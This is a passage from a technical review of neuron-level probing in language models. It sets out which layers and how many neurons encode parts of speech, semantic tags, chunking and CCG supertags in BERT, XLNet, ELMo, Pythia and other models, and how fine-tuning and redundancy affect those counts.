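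Most dependencies in ordinary text link nearby words, so the neurons for this task would tend to be in the lower layers. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) found that deeper layers were more likely to recover relations between distant words. The neuron counts mix short and long relations, so the peak at layers 4 and 5 may mostly reflect the short ones.

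The neurons for some labels are also in different layers from most of their task's neurons. In both 2020 and 2023, Durrani and colleagues found neurons for foreign words mainly in the final layers, although part-of-speech neurons are generally in lower layers. Neurons for adjectives and locations were in the lowest layers (layer 0 in BERT, layer 1 in XLNet and RoBERTa). Durrani and colleagues suggest that the model may identify such common classes from the word alone. This is plausible for locations, but their neurons are well below the layers that dominate semantic tagging in BERT.

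The result for foreign words is harder to interpret. The layer given for BERT is 13, although its layers run from 0 to 12, so the number presumably means the last one. Foreign words are also rare in the labelled newspaper text, and a probe trained on few examples of a label provides little evidence for choosing one layer over another. The result might reflect a real effect, since a model may need context to recognise that a word like *die* is German, but the sample is too small to rely on it heavily.

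### Does the layer with the most neurons hold the most information?

Dalvi and colleagues compared how the layers of BERT and XLNet respond to the same words and found that adjacent layers were very similar, except for the last two layers. Correlated neurons were also nearly always in the same layer or adjacent ones.

This makes the layer counts fragile, because a strong L1 penalty tends to keep only one of two near-copies. If 100 neurons in layer 5 had slightly more useful near-copies in layer 6, a probe could select all 100 from layer 6, even though probes trained on each layer alone would be almost equally accurate. Durrani and colleagues (2020) used different penalties for different tasks, which may explain part of the difference between the tasks' layer profiles.

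The ranking may favor neurons in the last layer. That layer differs more from the one below it than other layers do, so its neurons have fewer near-copies to share weight with, which could raise their rank. This can't fully explain the CCG result, because the same effect should also have put more part-of-speech neurons in the last layer.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this more directly in their work on making probes more efficient. For each task, they looked for the lowest layer whose probe came within 1% of the full probe's performance, and kept only the layers up to that one. For parts of speech in BERT, they kept the starting vectors and two blocks. For the other tasks, they report the share of the model's parameters this saved, which is enough to work out the number of blocks. The table compares the results with the layers that supply the most neurons in BERT.

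| Task | Layers supplying the most neurons in BERT | Layers kept in BERT | Layers kept in XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | spread over most layers | 0–2 | 0–1 |
| Semantic tagging | 4–7 | 0–2 | 0–1 |
| Chunking | middle and higher | 0–6 | 0–2 |
| CCG supertagging | final layers | 0–7 | 0–2 |

The order of the tasks holds up, which is good evidence that syntax becomes readable later than word-level properties, but their exact positions do not. Most of the information a probe uses for semantic tagging in BERT is available before layer 4. In XLNet, two blocks are nearly enough for CCG supertagging, although the joint probe selected more CCG neurons from the last layer than from any other. The later layers may add the final fraction of a point, or present the same information in a form that is easier for a linear probe to use. In either case, the probe would put weight on those layers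 even if the information first appeared earlier.

### Do larger generative models show the same order?

Recent studies of large generative models agree that word forms can be decoded from early layers, but they do not settle whether syntax is encoded in the final layers. They probe each layer separately, so they can test the order in which properties appear across layers but not how many neurons encode each property.

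In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. For English, a linear probe identified inflection, such as plural or past tense, with about 90 to 100% accuracy at every layer. Accuracy in Turkish was roughly 80 to 90%. The information is therefore present in the first layers, consistent with the neuron counts, but it does not fade in later ones. A joint probe may rely on low layers for suffixes because they work slightly better, even when a later layer would work almost as well.

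Accuracy at recovering a word's dictionary form (*walk* from *walked*) did fall with depth. In English it started at 80 to 100%, and in Turkish it dropped from 95% to 25%. However, selectivity for this task was close to zero throughout, so the high early scores may largely reflect memorising. Li and Subramani add that there are far more dictionary forms than inflections to choose from, which makes accuracy on the two tasks hard to compare.

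Their measurements also show a practical obstacle to joining the layers of newer models. Some activations in the middle layers of one Qwen2.5 model reach about 8,000, while those in a Llama model of the same generation stay around 30 to 40. Unless researchers first put all neurons on a common scale, a ranking by weight would place neurons with such large values near the bottom, regardless of what information they carry.

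Meaning tends to be easiest to read somewhat later than word forms. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1, tense is already easy to read in the early layers, while more abstract properties such as truth peak in the middle. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) reports the best results for relations between entities around layers 12 to 15 of 32 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The meanings of single words may peak earlier. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) describes a 2024 study that found this peak around layers 6 to 8 of 32 in Llama 2.

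These peaks are often broad. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tested relations such as synonymy and antonymy in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. The signal was centred near the middle of every model, and the relations peaked in no consistent order. These results fit reasonably well with a low-to-middle position for semantic tags, but they are not precise enough to confirm particular layers.

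Vigneaux and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct a sentence's syntactic dependency tree from the distances between word vectors. Even where the probe worked best in each model, its accuracy fell steeply as the gap between related words grew to a few words, then levelled off. This held for BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J, a generative model with 6 billion parameters. Layer profiles for syntax in generative models may therefore also depend on how many long relations the test text contains. Syntactic information can also remain readable to the end of the network. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested whether probes could tell who is to leave in sentences like *John promised Mary to leave*. In three Qwen3 models, accuracy stayed high through the final layers, but the exact shape of the curve is uncertain because there were only 48 test items.

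None of these tasks is CCG supertagging, and a generative model would be poorly suited to testing for the same result. The category of *meets* depends on the words that follow it, but a generative model reads from left to right, so its vector for the verb could contain at best a guess about those words.

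## How do the patterns differ between models?

BERT and XLNet need about the same number of neurons for each task, but most of XLNet's neurons are used for a single label and lie in a few layers, while BERT's tend to be used for several labels and come from every layer. Fine-tuning on sentence-level tasks widens this difference. Large generative models need about as many neurons for parts of speech as small ones do, but the layers that respond to phrases and sentences vary between model families.

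### Do smaller models need a larger share of their neurons?

The table gives the 2020 counts by Durrani and colleagues as shares of each model's neurons, for probes within 0.5 points of full accuracy.

| Model | Neurons | Part of speech | Semantic tagging | Chunking | CCG supertagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9,984 | 4% | 4% | 10% | 15% |
| XLNet | 9,984 | 4% | 4% | 10% | 15% |
| T-ELMo | 7,168 | 6% | 10% | 12% | 33% |
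| ELMo | 3,072 | 12% | 10% | 32% | 33% |

In 2023, Durrani and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet and found that all three needed the same shares of their neurons. BERT and RoBERTa have the same number of neurons.

ELMo's shares are larger mostly because it has fewer neurons in total, with only three layers to BERT's 13. With a margin of 2 points, even CCG supertagging takes almost the same number of neurons in all four models, from 675 in ELMo to 734 in XLNet. Durrani and colleagues found no correlation between the neuron counts and model size.

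T-ELMo's 33% for CCG depends heavily on the margin. Tightening the margin from 2 points to 0.5 raised accuracy by 1.6 points and required about 1,650 more neurons. The probe's settings may partly explain this, because the search selected an L1 penalty ten times as strong for T-ELMo on this task as for the other three models. A strong L1 penalty pushes most weights close to zero, which leaves LCA little basis for ordering the neurons after the first few hundred.

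### Neurons for one label or for several

LCA gives each label its own list of top neurons, and the lists can overlap. In 2020, Durrani and colleagues found that the lists for XLNet were much shorter than those for BERT, ELMo and T-ELMo. XLNet's combined lists for a task still contained about as many distinct neurons, so they must overlap less.

Suppose 400 neurons cover the 44 parts of speech. If each part of speech has a list of 30 neurons, the lists have 1,320 entries, so the average neuron appears on 3.3 lists. If each list has only ten neurons, there are 440 entries, and the average neuron appears on 1.1 lists. Durrani and colleagues conclude that XLNet's neurons are exclusive to particular properties, but they show the lists as bar charts and don't calculate the overlap.

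The search selected the same penalties for the BERT and XLNet probes on parts of speech and semantic tags, so the probe's settings don't explain this contrast between the two models. The same penalty can still affect them differently. If one model's activations are larger, its probe needs smaller weights, and the penalty has little effect. The comparison with ELMo and T-ELMo is weaker because their probes had smaller L2 penalties on these two tasks.

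Another result suggests that the XLNet probe relies on fewer neurons. When Durrani and colleagues set all but the top 20% of neurons in the probe's input to zero, without retraining, accuracy on semantic tags fell by 2.0 points in XLNet, 3.0 in RoBERTa and 7.8 in BERT. The losses, in the same order, were 3.9, 4.8 and 6.0 points on parts of speech and 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0 on chunking.

The lowest-ranked neurons give mixed evidence that XLNet is more focused than BERT. With only the bottom 20% of neurons left in the input, the part-of-speech probe was right 44.6% of the time on XLNet and 16.9% on BERT. If XLNet's probe relied less on its low-ranked neurons, it would more likely have scored lower than BERT's. It did score lower on semantic tags, with 25.4% for XLNet and 59.0% for BERT. XLNet's greater focus therefore seems to vary with the task.

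Durrani and colleagues suggest that XLNet's exclusive neurons could make its behaviour easier to predict, because a researcher could isolate the neurons for a given phenomenon. They did not test this by changing neurons inside the model.

### Few layers or all of them

XLNet's neurons also lie in fewer layers. The table gives rough estimates for the fullest layers of RoBERTa and XLNet, based on the scales of the 2023 bar charts, as with the estimate for BERT.

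| Task | Neurons per layer if spread evenly | BERT, fullest layer | RoBERTa, fullest layer | XLNet, fullest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 38 | about 80 | about 140 | about 200 |
| Semantic tagging | 38 | about 60 | about 70 | about 160 |
| CCG supertagging | 115 | about 175 | about 200 | about 500 |

A single layer supplies about 40% of XLNet's part-of-speech neurons and a third of its CCG neurons. RoBERTa falls between XLNet and BERT on parts of speech but is close to BERT on the other tasks. Durrani and colleagues write that the final layer supplies most of the neurons for syntactic tasks in XLNet and RoBERTa. For CCG, however, these scales imply a share well under half in both models, and only about an eighth in RoBERTa.

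Part-of-speech neurons come from every layer of both ELMo and BERT, but this is much weaker evidence of an even spread in ELMo, which has only three layers.

The neurons for personal pronouns and for one class of events come from different layers in different models, so a label's position in one model is a poor predictor of its position in another.

### Training objective or architecture?

The models differ in what they learned to predict. BERT learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one passage follows another. XLNet predicts words one at a time, in an order that changes from example to example, so it learns to use words on either side. ELMo combines two recurrent networks, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. T-ELMo keeps ELMo's objective but replaces the recurrent networks with transformers.

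BERT and XLNet are the same size, so the differences in their patterns could come from their different training objectives, but they could also come from their different training texts or from how each model splits words and encodes word positions. ELMo and T-ELMo have the same objective, but T-ELMo has seven layers and ELMo has three, so comparing them can't separate the effect of transformers from that of depth.

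RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words, as BERT did, but its part-of-speech neurons are more concentrated in particular layers, so that task alone does not produce BERT's even spread. One difference is that RoBERTa was not trained to judge whether two passages are consecutive. FlauBERT, a French model, was also trained without that task, and the scale of its part-of-speech chart goes up to 160, compared with 80 for English BERT and 70 for a German BERT.

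The multilingual models contradict one possible explanation, that the judgement about passages spreads neurons over the layers. XLM-R was also trained without this judgement, but its charts go up to only 70 or 80 in English, German and French, close to the 60 to 80 for multilingual BERT. Durrani and colleagues attribute the differences among the single-language models to their training data and objectives, but don't separate the effects of the two.

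Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Two copies of BERT that started from different random weights might distribute linguistic properties across their neurons differently, but neither study compared such copies. To separate the possible causes, researchers would need to train several copies of each model on the same text and change only the objective or only the architecture.

### What happens after fine-tuning?

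In 2023, Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six sentence-level GLUE tasks, using identical settings. They ranked the neurons again in each fine-tuned model and trained new probes on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked neurons. For parts of speech, each set contained 5% of the neurons.

The top-ranked neurons still worked well. Their largest drop in part-of-speech accuracy was from 96.49% to 94.71%, in XLNet after fine-tuning on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The lowest-ranked neurons changed much more, as shown in the table of part-of-speech accuracy (in percent), which lists the fine-tuning tasks in order of size.

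| Fine-tuned on | Training examples | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 93.20 | 93.21 | 91.20 |
| RTE | 2,490 | 93.11 | 90.42 | 87.96 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 93.13 | 91.11 | 78.83 |
| STS-B | 5,749 | 93.12 | 85.91 | 88.14 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 93.38 | 60.43 | 35.22 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 93.47 | 84.31 | 10.39 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 93.03 | 84.85 | 41.13 |

BERT's lowest-ranked neurons stayed near 93% in every case, while XLNet's fell to 10.39% after QNLI. Durrani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes linguistic information less distributed in XLNet and RoBERTa but not in BERT.

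The amount of training data seems to matter. XLNet's accuracy stayed above 78% after each of the three small tasks and dropped below 42% after each of the three large ones. RoBERTa shows a similar but weaker pattern. The type of task must matter as well, because MNLI has by far the most examples but lowered accuracy less than SST-2, a film-review sentiment task, did in both models and less than QNLI did in XLNet.

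The figure of 10.39% is suspiciously low. Singular common nouns make up roughly 13% of the labelled newspaper text, so even a probe trained on neurons with no information should score about that well by giving every word this label. This probe may have failed to train properly, perhaps because fine-tuning changed the scale of the activations. Still, XLNet also scored poorly after SST-2 and MNLI, so the general effect doesn't depend on this probe alone.

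The effect was similar for semantic tags, where XLNet's lowest-ranked neurons went from 88.80% to 17.84% after QNLI. On chunking, they fell only from 92.35% to 79.37%. The chunking sets contain 10% of the neurons instead of 5%, which may have made the loss smaller.

After fine-tuning, more of the top-ranked neurons in XLNet and RoBERTa came from lower layers, while the distribution in BERT hardly changed. For chunking, the shift was especially clear in XLNet after fine-tuning on QNLI and in RoBERTa after fine-tuning on SST-2. Each model's lowest-ranked neurons also lost the most accuracy on parts of speech after fine-tuning on that same task.

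After fine-tuning, the probe selects more neurons from lower layers. Durrani and colleagues describe this as neurons moving to lower layers, although only the selection changes. The most likely reason is that fine-tuning adapts the upper layers to the new task and removes some of their grammatical information, so the probe has to rely on lower layers.

That would explain the falling accuracies too. If a few upper layers lose most of their information about parts of speech, the 500 lowest-ranked neurons can all come from those layers, while the average neuron might have lost far less. Testing random sets of neurons in the fine-tuned models would show whether this happened, but Durrani and colleagues report results only for the top-ranked and bottom-ranked neurons.

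Nobody has explained why BERT is different. The same fine-tuning settings can change three models by different amounts, so BERT may have changed less than the other two. Measuring how far each model's vectors moved would be a first check of this.

### From BERT to generative models

Probes seem to be about as accurate on models that read only from left to right, as most current models do, as on other models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews 147 studies that used probes to look for syntactic knowledge. In its statistical model, left-to-right models scored 1.8 percentage points higher than others, with a standard error of 3 points, so the true difference could well be zero. Parts of speech and other word-level properties scored well above average in the same analysis.

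Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to how well models handle grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) used probes to extract syntactic features from 32 openly available models. These features did not predict how well the models did on targeted tests of English syntax. A difference between two models' probe results therefore doesn't imply a difference in how well they handle syntax.

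Neither result concerns how many neurons represent a property. The best evidence on how that number changes with model size comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied seven Pythia models, a family of generative models from the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All seven were trained on the same text in the same order, so comparing them is much cleaner than comparing BERT with XLNet.

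Gurnee and colleagues probed MLP neurons for more than 100 features, including 16 parts of speech, 29 dependency relations and 22 features of word form, such as past tense. Each probe made a binary classification, such as whether a word is a verb, using at most $k$ neurons from one layer. For word-form features, the negative examples came from the same word class, so a past-tense probe had to separate past-tense verbs from other verbs.

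They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision, the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

One well-chosen MLP neuron scored about 0.83 on average across all features and models, using the best layer for each. Eight well-chosen neurons scored between 0.89 and 0.91, depending on the selection method, while eight random neurons scored 0.76. These averages include features such as programming languages, so they aren't specific to grammar.

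Like the ten neurons for grammaticality, these small sets are for yes-or-no questions, so their sizes can't be compared with BERT's 400 neurons for parts of speech. But the method of choosing neurons had a similar effect to the one seen in BERT. For a single neuron, ranking MLP neurons by the difference between their average activations on positive and negative examples, much as Probeless does, worked slightly better than an L1 probe (0.832 against 0.818). For sets of eight, the L1 probe did better (0.906 against 0.890), as expected, because the ranking scores each neuron separately.

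### Does a larger model need fewer neurons?

On average, larger Pythia models represented features in fewer MLP neurons, but parts of speech were an exception. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how little the relation between the number of neurons and accuracy changed for parts of speech, although the models range from 12,288 to 524,288 MLP neurons. Since the number of neurons needed for a part of speech stayed much the same, the share must have fallen about fortyfold from the smallest model to the largest. The counts for ELMo and BERT show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

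Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models learn the most useful features first. Word classes are useful even in a small model, so the way they are represented may change little as models get larger. Facts about people, such as their occupation, are less useful, and only the larger models had single MLP neurons for some of these facts.

But increasing a model's size can also spread a property across more neurons. A small model might have one MLP neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each one is more specialised.

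Setting a single MLP neuron to zero also had less effect in larger models. When Gurnee and colleagues did this to a neuron that responds to French text, prediction error on French text rose by an average of 8% in the smallest model and only 0.2% in the largest. This shows that a neuron in a larger model can respond just as clearly but contribute much less to predictions, although the feature here is not a grammatical one.

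Some MLP neurons in the largest model match grammatical categories only approximately. One in layer 8 was active on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other past participles. Another, in layer 9, was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. A model's categories may differ from a grammarian's labels, which can raise the neuron count even if the model represents its own categories in very few neurons.

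Suffixes and prefixes were not concentrated in a few MLP neurons, although probes on many neurons identified them fairly accurately. Gurnee and colleagues think a model doesn't need such neurons because a token's starting vector already contains this information. Durrani and colleagues could find suffix neurons in BERT because they looked at the layers' output vectors, which include that information.

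The counts also depend on whether the neurons are hidden units in an MLP or positions in a layer's output vector. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which gives the individual units a special role. In principle, one could rotate the axes of a layer's output vector and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the model's behavior. The rotation would change the values at individual positions, and could change how many positions a probe needs. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect single MLP neurons to be meaningful more often than single positions in a layer's output.

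### Later work on sparse probes

Researchers still use sparse probing, now often to compare neurons with units they construct. For example, *Feature Hedging* (2025) uses it to probe for parts of speech in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's activations as many units, only a few of which are active at once.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared MLP neurons with the units of transcoders, which imitate a whole MLP. They tested eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The MLP neurons did at least as well as the transcoder units in every model.

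The tasks about particular two-word phrases were the exceptions, so Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 such phrases. MLP neurons still separated text with the phrase from text without it almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the passage that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never contained the phrase, while for transcoder units it did in 75.6% of cases.

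All the Pythia results could be misleading, because a sparse probe can find an MLP neuron that separates the examples in its data very well but mainly responds to something else. Gurnee and colleagues saw this in Pythia, where neurons that seemed to detect a phrase such as *social security* turned out to respond to many unrelated phrases. Parts of speech are much more common than any one phrase, so the problem may be smaller for them, but a high F1 score doesn't rule it out.

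### Phrase and sentence rhythms in Llama and Gemma

*Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* uses no labels or classifier. The test text is a long series of four-word English sentences, such as *fat rat sensed fear*, or four-syllable Chinese sentences. Each half of a sentence is a phrase. The method records the activation of every MLP neuron at each word or syllable and treats the recordings as if they were taken four times a second, so a sentence lasts one second and a phrase lasts half a second.

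A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into regular rhythms, measures how strongly each neuron's activation repeats once or twice a second. An MLP neuron counts as a sentence or phrase neuron if this strength meets two conditions. It must fall outside the range that contains 95% of the results from 1,000 random shuffles of the neuron's activations. Its difference from the strength on text with scrambled word order must also be at least two standard deviations above the average difference.

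Unlike a minimal neuron set, the resulting count includes every neuron that follows the rhythm, even if many of them carry the same signal.

It is also uncertain how much of the rhythm comes from syntax. In *fat rat sensed fear* and most of the other English sentences, the second and fourth words are nouns and the third is a verb. An MLP neuron that responded only to verbs would be active once per sentence and could be mistaken for a sentence neuron, while one that responded only to nouns would be active once per phrase and could be mistaken for a phrase neuron. Scrambling the word order doesn't rule this out, because it disrupts both the syntax and the regular order of word classes.

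Sentence and phrase rhythms also appeared in more natural sentences of eight or nine words, where word classes follow a less regular pattern, but they were weaker in Wikipedia text. Even there, a neuron that tracks position could produce a sentence rhythm. With their own method, Durrani and colleagues found such a neuron, whose activation was strongly positive at the start of a sentence and strongly negative at the end.

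In the Chinese test, sentence and phrase neurons were most common in the later layers of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4, in the middle layers of GPT-2, and in the early layers of Gemma. The two kinds tended to occur in the same layers, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.99 across the six models. The Llama results resemble the concentration of CCG neurons in the last layers of XLNet, but the Gemma results show that sentence and phrase neurons are not always most common in late layers.

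The highest share in any layer was lower in the newer version of each family. Llama 2 peaked at 11% and Llama 3.1 at only 4.5%, while Gemma's peak of 27% compares with 22% for its successor, Gemma 2. *HFTP* suggests that the newer models may use fewer neurons for syntax to handle other complex tasks.

The method can't establish this, because its second test compares each neuron with the average for the same model. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 2% of the neurons would pass that test for each rhythm, however strongly the model as a whole responded to syntax. The lower peak in Llama 3.1 could therefore mean that it has no fewer sentence and phrase neurons than Llama 2, but that they are spread more evenly over the layers. Comparing the totals under the same fixed threshold would show whether Llama 3.1 has fewer of these neurons.

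## Do other neurons carry the same information?

Other neurons mostly do carry the same information. A new probe trained on a random 5% of BERT's neurons identifies parts of speech with 94.12% accuracy, compared with 95.92% for the top-ranked 5% and 93.20% for the lowest-ranked 5%. An earlier test without retraining had suggested that only complex tasks, such as CCG supertagging, had this redundancy.

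### Keeping 20% of the neurons without retraining

In 2020, Durrani and colleagues tested their neuron rankings by ablating the probe's inputs. They trained a probe on all of a model's neurons, then set all but 20% of its inputs (about 2,000 neurons in BERT) to zero on the test text. They did not alter the language model or retrain the probe. The table shows the probe's accuracy for BERT in percent.

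| Task | All neurons | Top-ranked 20% | Random 20% | Lowest-ranked 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.04 | 90.16 | 28.45 | 16.86 |
| Semantic tagging | 92.09 | 84.32 | 64.28 | 59.02 |
| Chunking | 95.01 | 89.01 | 75.83 | 66.82 |
| CCG supertagging | 92.16 | 75.13 | 71.11 | 59.13 |

For part-of-speech tagging, the choice of neurons matters a lot. A probe trained on the lowest-ranked 20% of neurons does little better than labeling every word a singular common noun. For CCG supertagging, a probe trained on the top-ranked neurons scores only four points higher than one trained on random neurons.

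This small gap is why Durrani and colleagues consider information about complex tasks redundant. A random fifth of the neurons reaches 71% accuracy on CCG, which is far too high for guessing among 1,272 labels, so it must include much of what the probe uses. If a few neurons held everything the probe needed, a random fifth would miss most of them and accuracy would fall sharply, as it does on parts of speech. Keeping only the top-ranked neurons lowers accuracy by 17 points on CCG and by no more than 8 on the other tasks, so the CCG probe also relies heavily on lower-ranked neurons.

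But this shows how the probe distributes its weights, which may differ from how BERT distributes the information. Suppose a probe spreads its weights evenly over many similar neurons. A random fifth of them gives every label about a fifth of its usual score, so the label with the highest score usually stays the same. If the probe puts nearly all its weight on a few neurons, a random fifth of all the neurons will miss most of those few. The L1 penalty, which encourages concentrated weights, was much weaker for the CCG probe than for the part-of-speech probe.

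The penalties can't fully explain these results, because semantic tagging had the same penalties as part-of-speech tagging and still scored 64% with random neurons. Task complexity alone doesn't explain the small gap on CCG in BERT either, because with the same penalties, the top-ranked neurons in ELMo beat random ones by 27 points on CCG (68.19% against 41.17%). A fifth of ELMo is only about 600 neurons, which may be too few for a random selection to contain enough information for the task.

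Setting a neuron to zero can also distort the probe's scores when the neuron carries no information. If a neuron is always close to 5 and has a weight of 0.2 for some label, it adds about 1 to that label's score on every word, which the probe's other parameters offset. Setting the neuron to zero removes the 1 but leaves the offset, so the label's score is about 1 too low.

### Retraining on random and lowest-ranked neurons

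In 2023, Durrani and colleagues trained new probes on either random neurons or the lowest-ranked ones, using the same number of neurons as in the minimal set. The table shows the results for English BERT in percent.

| Task | Neurons kept | All neurons | Top-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 5% | 96.16 | 95.92 | 94.12 | 93.20 |
| Semantic tagging | 5% | 92.11 | 92.18 | 90.01 | 90.00 |
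| Chunking | 10% | 95.09 | 94.99 | 92.57 | 91.60 |
| Dependency labelling | 15% | 91.90 | 91.18 | 90.90 | 88.01 |

The difference in accuracy between the old and new probes is largest for the neurons ranked lowest for part of speech. The probe with its old weights was 16.86% accurate using about 2,000 of these neurons, while a new probe was 93.20% accurate using about 500.

XLNet and RoBERTa gave similar results. On the first three tasks, random neurons scored within three points of the top-ranked ones, and on chunking in XLNet the lowest-ranked neurons (92.35%) beat the random ones (91.63%). In multilingual BERT, the ranking made practically no difference to scores on English part-of-speech tagging. The top-ranked 5% of neurons scored 94.60%, the random 5% 94.55%, and the lowest-ranked 5% 94.48%, the same as all the neurons together.

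A probe on BERT's starting vectors, which contain no context, already identifies 89.6% of parts of speech, so most of the 93.20% accuracy can be reached without context. Chunking is a better test because the starting vectors give only 77.5%. The lowest-ranked neurons reach 91.60%, so they must carry a lot of information about context.

The ranking also identifies neurons that are more useful to a probe. For parts of speech in BERT, a probe on random neurons makes 44% more errors than one on top-ranked neurons, and a probe on the lowest-ranked neurons makes 67% more. A random 5% of neurons would also fail the one-point margin that defines the minimal neuron set. Durrani and colleagues tested only sets of the same size, so we don't know how many random neurons would be enough to meet that margin. They also don't report this comparison for CCG, the task for which they first proposed redundancy.

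### A signal copied into 100 neurons

A made-up example shows how the two tests can disagree. A model has 1,000 neurons, and 100 of them carry the same signal, +1 on verbs and −1 on all other words. The other 900 carry no information about verbs. A probe with a strong L1 penalty could put all its weight on one of the 100 copies, so the minimal neuron set would contain a single neuron.

If we keep a random 20% of the neurons without retraining the probe, the one neuron it uses is kept one time in five, and otherwise the probe does no better than chance. But if we train a new probe on 50 random neurons, they will include at least one copy in more than 99% of cases. The 50 lowest-ranked neurons will nearly always include a copy too, because the 99 unused copies and the 900 useless neurons all have zero weight, so the copies can fall anywhere among them in the ranking.

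Ablating neurons in a trained probe's input measures which neurons that probe relies on, so finding which neurons contain enough information for some probe to work requires retraining.

Real copies are imperfect, so suppose that each copy also has its own random noise, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If verbs and other words are equally common, one copy identifies verbs with 84% accuracy. Averaging five copies raises this to 98.7%, seven to 99.6%, and all 100 to practically 100%. The minimal neuron set then has five members with a margin of 2 points and seven with a margin of 0.5. Any seven copies would do, and there are about 16 billion ways to choose them. Adding another 100 copies would leave the count at seven, because it depends on how noisy the copies are rather than on how many there are.

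### Grouping neurons that behave alike

Dalvi and colleagues looked for copies in BERT and XLNet directly, with a method called correlation clustering. They recorded every neuron's activation on about 44,000 words of newspaper text and calculated the correlation between each pair of neurons. They then defined the distance between neurons $x$ and $y$ as

$$d(x,y) = 1 - |\mathrm{corr}(x,y)|$$

The absolute value means that two neurons also count as similar if one rises whenever the other falls. A probe can use either neuron, since replacing one with the other only requires reversing the sign of the weight.

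The algorithm starts with each neuron in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between them, until that distance exceeds a threshold. It uses no linguistic labels. Dalvi and colleagues picked one neuron at random from each group and trained probes on this reduced set. The table shows probe accuracy in percent on the word-level tasks for BERT.

| Distance threshold | Neurons left | Part of speech | Semantic tagging | Chunking | CCG supertagging |
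|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no grouping | 9,984 | 95.7 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| 0.3 | about 2,570 | 96.2 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.3 |
| 0.5 | about 1,210 | 96.4 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 91.6 |
| 0.7 | about 790 | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 91.6 |
| 0.9 | 357 to 443 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 91.0 | 89.9 |

Dalvi and colleagues conclude from the results at 0.7 that 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's can be removed without any loss of average accuracy. The average over all eleven tasks went from 88.3% to 88.2% in BERT and from 87.8% to 88.5% in XLNet.

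On the same tasks, BERT and XLNet lose about the same share of their neurons, 92% on the four word-level tasks and about 85% on all eleven. The 85% given for BERT covers all eleven tasks, while the 92% given for XLNet matches only the word-level average, so the two figures don't show that XLNet is more redundant. With a strict threshold of 0.1, which merges only groups with an average correlation of at least 0.9, about 6,800 neurons remain in BERT and 9,000 in XLNet on the word-level tasks, so BERT has more near-copies.

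A threshold of 0.7 is very loose because it lets groups merge when their average correlation is only 0.3. Two neurons with that correlation share just 9% of their variance, so it would be misleading to call them duplicates. At this setting, the method is more like choosing about 800 neurons that differ from one another. The result also holds at a stricter threshold of 0.3, where three quarters of BERT's neurons are removed and accuracy is higher than before on all four tasks.

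Removing neurons can't add information, so the rise in accuracy must come from the probe. The CCG probe has far more weights than training words, and with fewer inputs it probably picks up fewer accidental patterns. The full probe's lower accuracy also lowers the standard that minimal neuron sets have to meet. For CCG, Dalvi and colleagues accepted 330 top-ranked neurons with 88.7% accuracy because the full probe in that experiment reached only 89.9%. The same set would narrowly miss the required 97% if it were measured against the 91.6% that a probe can reach with 792 neurons.

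For chunking, choosing neurons without labels works about as well as ranking them. The minimal set of 750 neurons scored 93.8%, and a set of 795 neurons, one from each cluster, scored 94.1%. The neurons in the minimal set may have no special connection with chunking and work only because there are enough of them and they are varied enough.

### Redundancy without copies

Neurons can also be redundant when no two of them are alike. Suppose the 768 values in a layer were all different mixtures of the same 40 underlying quantities. Any 40 neurons would then normally give 40 equations with 40 unknowns, enough to work out the other 728 values. Clustering compares neurons only in pairs, so it could miss this redundancy.

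In image-recognition networks, different sets of neurons seem to carry much of the same information. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on random neurons from the second-to-last layer of 30 such networks. In ResNet50, probes using a random 20% of the layer's 2,048 neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy at sorting pictures into ten classes. Different random selections gave nearly the same result.

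To find out why, Nanda and colleagues compared random neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. When the sets were small, the principal components worked better. Once the sets exceeded about 20% of the layer's size, random neurons were roughly as good as the same number of principal components. So a large enough random sample captures most of the variation that any set of that size could.

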